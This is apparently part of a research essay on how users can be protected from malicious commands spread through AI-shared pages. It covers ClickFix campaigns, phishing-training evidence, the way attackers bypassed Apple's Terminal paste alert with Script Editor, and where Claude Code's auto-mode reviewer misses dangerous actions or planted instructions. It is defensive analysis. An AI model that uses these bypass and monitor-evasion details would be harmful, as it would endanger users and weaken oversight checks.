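When an assistant checks something for a user, the user gets a better answer but may learn nothing about how to check. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) tested this with news stories in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether pictures with headlines were real or fake. In each session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones without help. The chatbot searched the web, presented the evidence it found and tried to persuade people of the right answer.

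People were about 21 percentage points more accurate after talking to the chatbot than before. But their accuracy on new items right after the conversation was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Nearly all of that decline came from failing to recognize fake stories.

The study doesn't show that the chatbot damaged people's judgment. Nobody did the same task for four weeks without a chatbot, so boredom or fatigue after a long conversation could have caused the decline. People's accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7.

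The results give reason to doubt that people learn to check by watching an assistant do it. After three sessions of seeing the chatbot look for evidence, participants showed no sign of improvement. One explained that the chatbot had emphasized checking several sources but added, "They did this for me, so I was fairly passive." Others felt they had learned. Rani and colleagues classified 27% of participants as initially skeptical of the chatbot but gradually coming to trust it, and one of this group reported learning to compare credible sources.

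But the chatbot's task was to persuade people, and a chatbot designed to teach might do better. Participants who were asked more guiding questions tended to be better at recognizing fake stories on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). They did slightly worse while the chatbot was helping, though that could be chance. A teaching method that hinders people at first but helps them later would look bad in a single-session test. However, the study compared many conversational strategies, so some correlations of this size would appear by chance. People who were already good at spotting fakes may also have had different conversations with the chatbot, which could explain the correlation.

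The longer disk-space answer leaves more of the checking to the user, who has to run the preview and look at the result. That may teach more than watching an assistant collect evidence, but Rani and colleagues did not test whether it does.

### Guided security checks and phishing training

In *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users*, Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) describe a small trial of guided security practice for people without technical backgrounds. They built a security check for OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands and edit files on its user's computer. The user types "safe check" to get a list of problems, follows plain-language guides to fix them, and runs the check again.

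Ten volunteers tried it. All completed the scan and fixed at least one problem, and six fixed everything. Their average rating of their own ability to verify a repair rose from 3.3 to 3.9 on a five-point scale. Their rating of how well they understood the risks fell slightly, from 3.8 to 3.6, and some explained that the exercise had revealed gaps in their knowledge.

Six of the seven people who understood the guides fixed everything, compared with none of the three who found them confusing. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, although people with more computer experience may have been better at both following the guides and making the repairs. If understanding was the main obstacle, explaining every command will help only readers who can follow the explanation.

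The trial had no comparison group, and Zheng and colleagues measured confidence immediately after the task. The trial also gave participants more practice at following instructions than at questioning them. Participants typed the phrases they were given, made the repairs the tool suggested and asked the same tool whether the repairs had worked. Someone who learned only that routine would be easy to fool with a fake security check.

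Phishing training offers much more evidence about whether a lesson changes what people do next time, because employers can send fake phishing emails and count the clicks. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) cites a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of more than 14,000 employees, in which those who clicked on a fake phishing email saw a page of voluntary training. The training was ineffective and sometimes made people more likely to fall for later emails.

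*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 campaigns of this kind at a large American university between 2016 and 2020. The campaigns covered 19,341 employees, who saw a short lesson whenever they clicked. About 20% of people who clicked on one fake email also clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, Hydari and colleagues estimated that clicking and then seeing the lesson raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

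Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the estimate combines the effects of the lesson and the click. Clicking on a suspicious link and coming to no harm might make people bolder, even if the lesson itself helps a little. People who spent time on the lesson were more likely to click again than people who dismissed it, which fits this explanation. But in the experiment by Baillon and colleagues described earlier, people caught by a simulated attack became more alert.

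The increase in clicking largely disappeared when the lesson appealed to emotion or simple rules of thumb, or encouraged people to report suspicious emails. It was slightly larger when the lesson pointed out the telltale signs in the email. If the same applies to commands, a simple instruction about when to stop may be more useful than a part-by-part explanation. But the university didn't randomly assign the lessons, and each one came with a different fake email, so the emails could explain some of the difference between lessons.

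### Extra effort and repetition

The text around the longer disk-space answer is about 130 words and takes roughly half a minute to read. At the $20 an hour assumed earlier, that time costs about 15 cents, not counting any time spent checking. This is about the same as the expected loss from an unchecked command in that example. For a single command from a reliable assistant, the longer answer is barely worth reading unless it also prepares the user for more dangerous sources.

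People also tend to dislike being slowed down. In the meal experiment, people who had to think first rated the system as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they were not significantly less willing to use it often. One person Ghosh and colleagues interviewed complained that the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". De Jong warns that customers may switch to a competitor that offers the same help without the extra steps, and that employers who reward speed have little reason to keep those steps.

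Users who most need an explanation may be the least likely to read it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study of 77 people who used a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied on the model most tended to copy whole paragraphs without understanding the task. A copy button beside a command makes it easy to skip the rest of the answer.

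Repeated cautions may also lose their effect over time, as security warnings do, and single-session experiments would not detect this. De Jong warns that people could come to depend even on prompts that keep working. If someone checks a command only when an assistant suggests it, they will have no such prompt when they get a command from an attacker's page.

Developers have to weigh these drawbacks against what users want. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn how to write it. It makes an exception for people who have said they want to improve their own skills. It also accepts people's trust in a source they can't easily check, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to its reliability.

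Under that guidance, a Mac owner who only wants a cleaner disk doesn't need a lesson in Terminal. But the condition about reliability is hard to meet if the owner never checks anything and can't tell an assistant's page from a stranger's. As a compromise, the assistant could give the longer answer only for commands that delete files, download programs or change security settings. Users would then see it less often and might pay more attention to it. But they would mostly practice pasting commands that come without instructions for checking them.

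### When the attacker explains the command too

An attacker can copy nearly everything in the longer answer. Anyone who gets ChatGPT to write a malicious page can have it add a part-by-part explanation with almost no extra effort. The explanation could be false, and the supposed preview could be the harmful command. A supposed link to Apple's advice could lead to an imitation of Apple's website.

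If assistants always explained their commands, users might come to treat an explanation as a sign of safety. An attacker's page that explained its commands could then be more convincing than it is today, especially to people who see the explanation but don't read it.

The hardest parts to copy are those that users carry out or remember without help from the page. An attacker can tell readers to look up the command in the Mac's manual, but anyone who does so may discover the deception. The attacker can also leave out the advice to stop at a password request, or explain that the request is normal, but a user who remembered that advice from an assistant would still have a reason to stop. This depends on the user applying the assistant's advice to another source, which none of the experiments described here tested.

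A direct test would randomly assign people to receive commands with or without explanations from an assistant for several months. Everyone would then see a harmless imitation of an attacker's page, which would include an explanation for half of each group.

If people learn to check from explained answers, they should paste less often from both versions of the page than people used to bare commands. If they learn only to expect an explanation, they should paste less often from the version without one, but at least as often from the version with one. Suppose half of the people used to bare commands would paste from a given version. The researchers would need to show that version to about 390 people from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a lower rate of 40% among people used to explained commands.

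## Safeguards that do not depend on the user's attention

The longer disk-space answer helps only people who read it, and an attacker can copy most of it. A rival approach assumes that people will not check commands reliably, whatever an assistant writes around them, and looks for protection that works even when they don't check. That assumption has good support. Only 13.6% of the testers in Anthropic's coding study refused a clearly dangerous command, and if Herley is right about the effort checking takes, many people are sensible not to check most of the time.

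If such protection works, it matters much less whether assistants have taught people to defer. The victim of the disk-space attack went from Google's search results to a page on OpenAI's website and then to Apple's Terminal. Each of those companies had a chance to stop the attack, even if the victim never noticed anything wrong.

### Search results and advertisements

Search companies have the earliest chance to stop these attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* reports that, according to Push Security, people reach four out of five ClickFix attacks through search results rather than email.

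In the reported cases, Google acted after the attack. It told IT Brew (2025) that it had suspended the advertising accounts behind the shared chats of December 2025 after researchers reported them. Attackers soon found other accounts. During the last 25 days of the 2026 campaign that Trend Micro followed, the attackers used 33 new Google ad campaigns, whereas a single one had brought in most of the visitors in the first wave. Google may have been closing the ad campaigns quickly, or the attackers may have been testing different ads.

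Checking an advertiser's identity does little good when the attacker has hijacked an honest company's account. Checking where the ad leads may help more. Trend Micro recommends stricter verification for ads that link to shared chats. This would rarely affect honest advertisers, since few of them would pay to promote an anonymous conversation. Attackers could respond by sending people through an innocent-looking page first, or by manipulating ordinary search rankings.

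In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew an option that let search engines list shared ChatGPT conversations, after people's private details turned up in Google (Fortune, 2025). Four months later, Huntress still found malicious ChatGPT conversations near the top of Google's results.

### Labels, removal and separate web addresses

*Shared AI Links* (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic became web hosts when they let users publish pages, but did not adopt a host's usual safeguards, such as screening content and marking official pages. It criticizes both companies for not responding to the abuse. Anthropic has since banned the accounts that Trend Micro reported and promised further protections, which Trend Micro did not describe.

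Both companies label shared pages, but Anthropic puts the same notice on every artifact, so it can't help anyone tell a malicious artifact from a harmless one. People who often see it on harmless pages will probably start to ignore it. The fake Claude download page of July 2026 led to infections despite the notice. The notice may have deterred some visitors, but nobody compared the page with an unlabeled one.

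Removing malicious pages limits the damage but rarely happens soon enough to prevent it. Huntress says these campaigns may last only hours or days before the provider removes the page. Trend Micro's counts suggest that attackers can make up for removals by publishing more pages. The attackers' 92 GitLab sites drew about 21 visits each, while their shared chats on claude.ai drew about six each. The chats may have drawn fewer visits because Anthropic removed them quickly, or because the attackers published many of them, since publishing was free.

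An assistant's developer could also screen pages before publishing them. When Kaspersky asked ChatGPT whether to follow the malicious Atlas instructions, it answered that they were unsafe, so OpenAI could presumably have run a similar check before publishing the chat. Flagging every chat that contains commands would catch many honest ones about installing software. Trend Micro suggests looking for shared chats that both contain commands and receive visitors from paid ads, a combination that should be rare among honest users. Either check might have missed the "Plus 5.6" Custom GPT, which gave people a link to another website that contained the harmful command.

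Providers could also move user-made pages off the assistant's main domain. GitLab publishes them on gitlab.io instead of gitlab.com and gives each site its own subdomain, so a company can block one malicious site without blocking the rest. A network filter usually can't detect which page someone is visiting within an encrypted website, so to block one shared chat it might have to block all of claude.ai. In the attacks of July and September 2026, artifacts were still hosted on claude.ai and Custom GPTs on chatgpt.com.

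A separate address probably wouldn't make many people suspicious, since about three-quarters of the visits in Trend Micro's data went to gitlab.io. The separate address would mainly help security software, which mostly trusts pages on chatgpt.com, according to Push Security.

### Warnings when someone pastes a command

In March 2026, Apple added a safeguard to macOS 26.4 that can stop a paste into Terminal and display the message "Possible malware, Paste blocked". MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reproduces the rest of the alert, a warning that scammers often use websites, chat agents or phone calls to tell people to paste text into Terminal.

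Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* says the alert appears to people who don't regularly use Terminal and have copied a command from a source such as a website, chat agent or email app. They can override it by clicking "Paste Anyway". If the Mac recognizes known malware in the command, it displays a different alert, for which Apple mentions no "Paste Anyway" button.

Wardle (2026), in *No Paste for You!*, worked out how the protection operates. Before the text reaches Terminal, macOS sends it to XProtect, the built-in malware protection, along with the names of the apps it is moving between, and XProtect can allow or block it. An attacker therefore can't avoid the check just by writing a more convincing page. Wardle had added a similar feature to BlockBlock, a free security tool, in February, but Apple doesn't give outside developers access to XProtect's more reliable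 method.

Apple does not show the alert to regular Terminal users, which reduces the risk that people get used to it and should prevent most of the annoyance that Cult of Mac warned it might cause power users. But this also means Apple does not warn the technically proficient people whom Trend Micro believes the attackers it studied were targeting.

Attackers found a way around the alert within weeks. *ClickFix technique uses Script Editor instead of Terminal on macOS* (Xhaflaire, April 8, 2026) describes a fake Apple page titled "Reclaim disk space on your Mac". Its "Execute" button opened Script Editor, another Mac program that can run commands, with the attacker's script already filled in. The victim didn't have to paste anything, so the Terminal alert never appeared. They still had to let the browser open Script Editor and then run the script, and macOS 26.4 added another warning before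 the script ran. But these steps look more like the requests people approve every day.

Other attackers kept using Terminal. The campaign Trend Micro described continued into June, and Huntress mentions a similar one that Cato Networks reported in August. The victims may have had older versions of macOS or clicked "Paste Anyway", which an attacker can tell them to do. Apple's support page doesn't give the number of people who override the alert, so the alert could have prevented most such infections or very few.

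Browsers have a similar safeguard against the older scam of getting people to paste code into the developer console. Chrome and Firefox make first-time users type "allow pasting" before the console accepts it. This interrupts the routine of copying and pasting, but an attacker can tell users to type the phrase.

Huntress recommends stronger controls for businesses, including application allow-listing, in which a computer runs only programs the company has approved. This could stop a password stealer even after an employee has pasted the command. It would also block legitimate programs the company hadn't yet approved.

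### Running commands in isolation

Claude Code can run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% within the company. Fewer interruptions may help people stay alert, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented.

The disk-space attack would have failed if Terminal had run cleaning commands in a sandbox without a network connection, because the attacker's command had to download malware. Genuine commands for clearing temporary files would still work, since they don't need the internet. But commands in the sandbox would need access to the owner's real files to clear any space, so the sandbox couldn't prevent a bad command from deleting the wrong ones. It also wouldn't help someone following a fake installation guide, because installing software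 usually requires a connection.

Anthropic warns in its documentation that a sandbox reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk. A sandbox with internet access can leak anything the agent can read. Sandboxes also take work to maintain, because users have to configure each new capability.

People could instead try a suspicious command in a sandbox first, but some attacks already behave differently depending on the visitor or machine. The download site behind the fake ChatGPT outage showed automated scanners something harmless. In the campaign Trend Micro described, the attackers' script didn't install the password stealer if the Mac had a Russian keyboard layout. Malware can check for a sandbox in the same way, so a harmless test run is only weak evidence that a command is safe.

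### Automatic checks instead of permission prompts

Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with automatic checks. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

Claude Code's auto mode lets Claude read files and edit those in the current project without a check. A second AI model reviews riskier actions, including most commands. It first makes a quick decision that errs toward blocking, then reasons more carefully about anything it flagged. If it blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

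The reviewing model receives the user's requests and Claude's proposed actions, but not Claude's explanations or the web pages Claude has read. Anthropic withholds these so that neither Claude nor an attacker's text can persuade the model to approve an action. A person reading an attacker's page is more vulnerable because they see the reassurances along with the command.

Anthropic gave auto mode the same dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 testers. Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and its performance did not decline in long sessions. Testers blocked only six commands that auto mode had allowed, so using both together would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

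Across Anthropic's published tests, auto mode missed between 5.7% and 17% of dangerous actions. The first three rows of the table come from an earlier version.

| Test | Actions tested | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
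| Dangerous commands from the tester study | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Not stated | Missed 7% |

The 17% figure is the most realistic measure of missed dangers, but it comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an outside test using deliberately ambiguous requests, in which auto mode missed most of the risky actions.

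In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorized by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the project's history. The user would know whether they meant that. This suggests using automatic checks to judge whether a command is dangerous, and asking people mainly what they intended.

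Such questions could be rare. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 ordinary actions would produce 20 mistaken blocks. But rarity alone probably won't make people careful, since most testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early in a session. The question should also look different from ordinary prompts and require a different response. In experiments by Vance and colleagues, these differences reduced the spread of habituation. Anthropic did not report whether people answer auto mode's rarer questions more carefully.

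An agent could also protect the Mac owner by clearing the disk itself, so that the owner never visits the attacker's page. But the agent might then read that page itself and follow the attacker's instructions. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to plant such instructions failed against Claude models in auto mode. Only 0.09% succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode added.

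Anthropic concedes auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Calling back before resetting a password

Help desks can also use a check that works even when the agent notices nothing suspicious. When someone phones to ask for a new password, the agent hangs up and calls the employee at the number in the company's records. A criminal with a convincing story still won't get the password, because the real employee answers the phone.

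One of the four Dutch help desks described earlier did something similar when it told the researchers to call from the number on file. This is less secure than calling back, because criminals can fake the number the agent sees.

Criminals can still try to control the number that the agent calls. They might ask the desk to update it a few days before requesting the reset, or persuade a phone company to transfer the employee's number to them. The desk therefore needs to verify number changes at least as strictly as password resets. It also needs another way to verify employees who have lost their phones, such as a video call with their manager.

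A written rule also depends on agents following it, and Clorox alleges that Cognizant's agents ignored theirs. Companies could enforce the rule with software that won't issue a new password until the agent enters a code sent to the employee's registered phone. The employee would read out the code during the call-back.

Call-backs cost little compared with the possible loss. If a desk handles 100 resets a day, each call-back takes three minutes, and agents' time costs $30 an hour, the calls would cost $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year. Clorox estimated its damages at $380 million. Even if employees' lost time made the total cost ten times as high, the calls would pay for themselves by preventing one loss of that size about every 700 years.

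### False alarms and careless users

People tend to switch off safeguards that interrupt them too often. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off all permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 1 command in 20,000 is harmful. A check that catches 89% of harmful commands and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones would raise about 80 false alarms for each harmful command, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real. A person who saw all of these would soon learn to click "Paste Anyway". A false alarm disrupts a coding agent's work little, because the agent can usually find another way to do the task.

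False alarms can also make a safeguard look more useful than it is. Anthropic says auto mode blocked something in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, and calls this evidence that it is "doing real work". But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would contain at least one mistaken block.

Stronger protection may also make people check even less. Economists call this risk compensation and have long debated whether drivers who wear seat belts take more risks. The 1993 flight simulation gives some reason to expect it among users of assistants, since participants stopped watching automation that behaved consistently.

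But people would have to become extremely careless to cancel out the benefit of a good safeguard. Suppose that a share *c* of people would catch an attack on their own, and that a safeguard blocks a share *b* of attacks. Even if the safeguard makes everyone stop checking, the share of attacks that succeed changes from 1 − *c* to 1 − *b*, so people are worse off only if *c* is greater than *b*. If *c* is 13.6%, as among Anthropic's testers, a safeguard that blocks 20% of attacks still leaves people safer on average.

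Apple's Terminal alert does nothing against the Script Editor attack, so anyone who had stopped checking because of the alert would be more exposed to that attack than before, and more exposed on older Macs without the alert. Some people might even take the lack of an alert as a sign that a command is safe. Safeguards that users never see, such as better checks on advertisements, are less likely to have this effect, because people can't easily rely on protection they don't know about.
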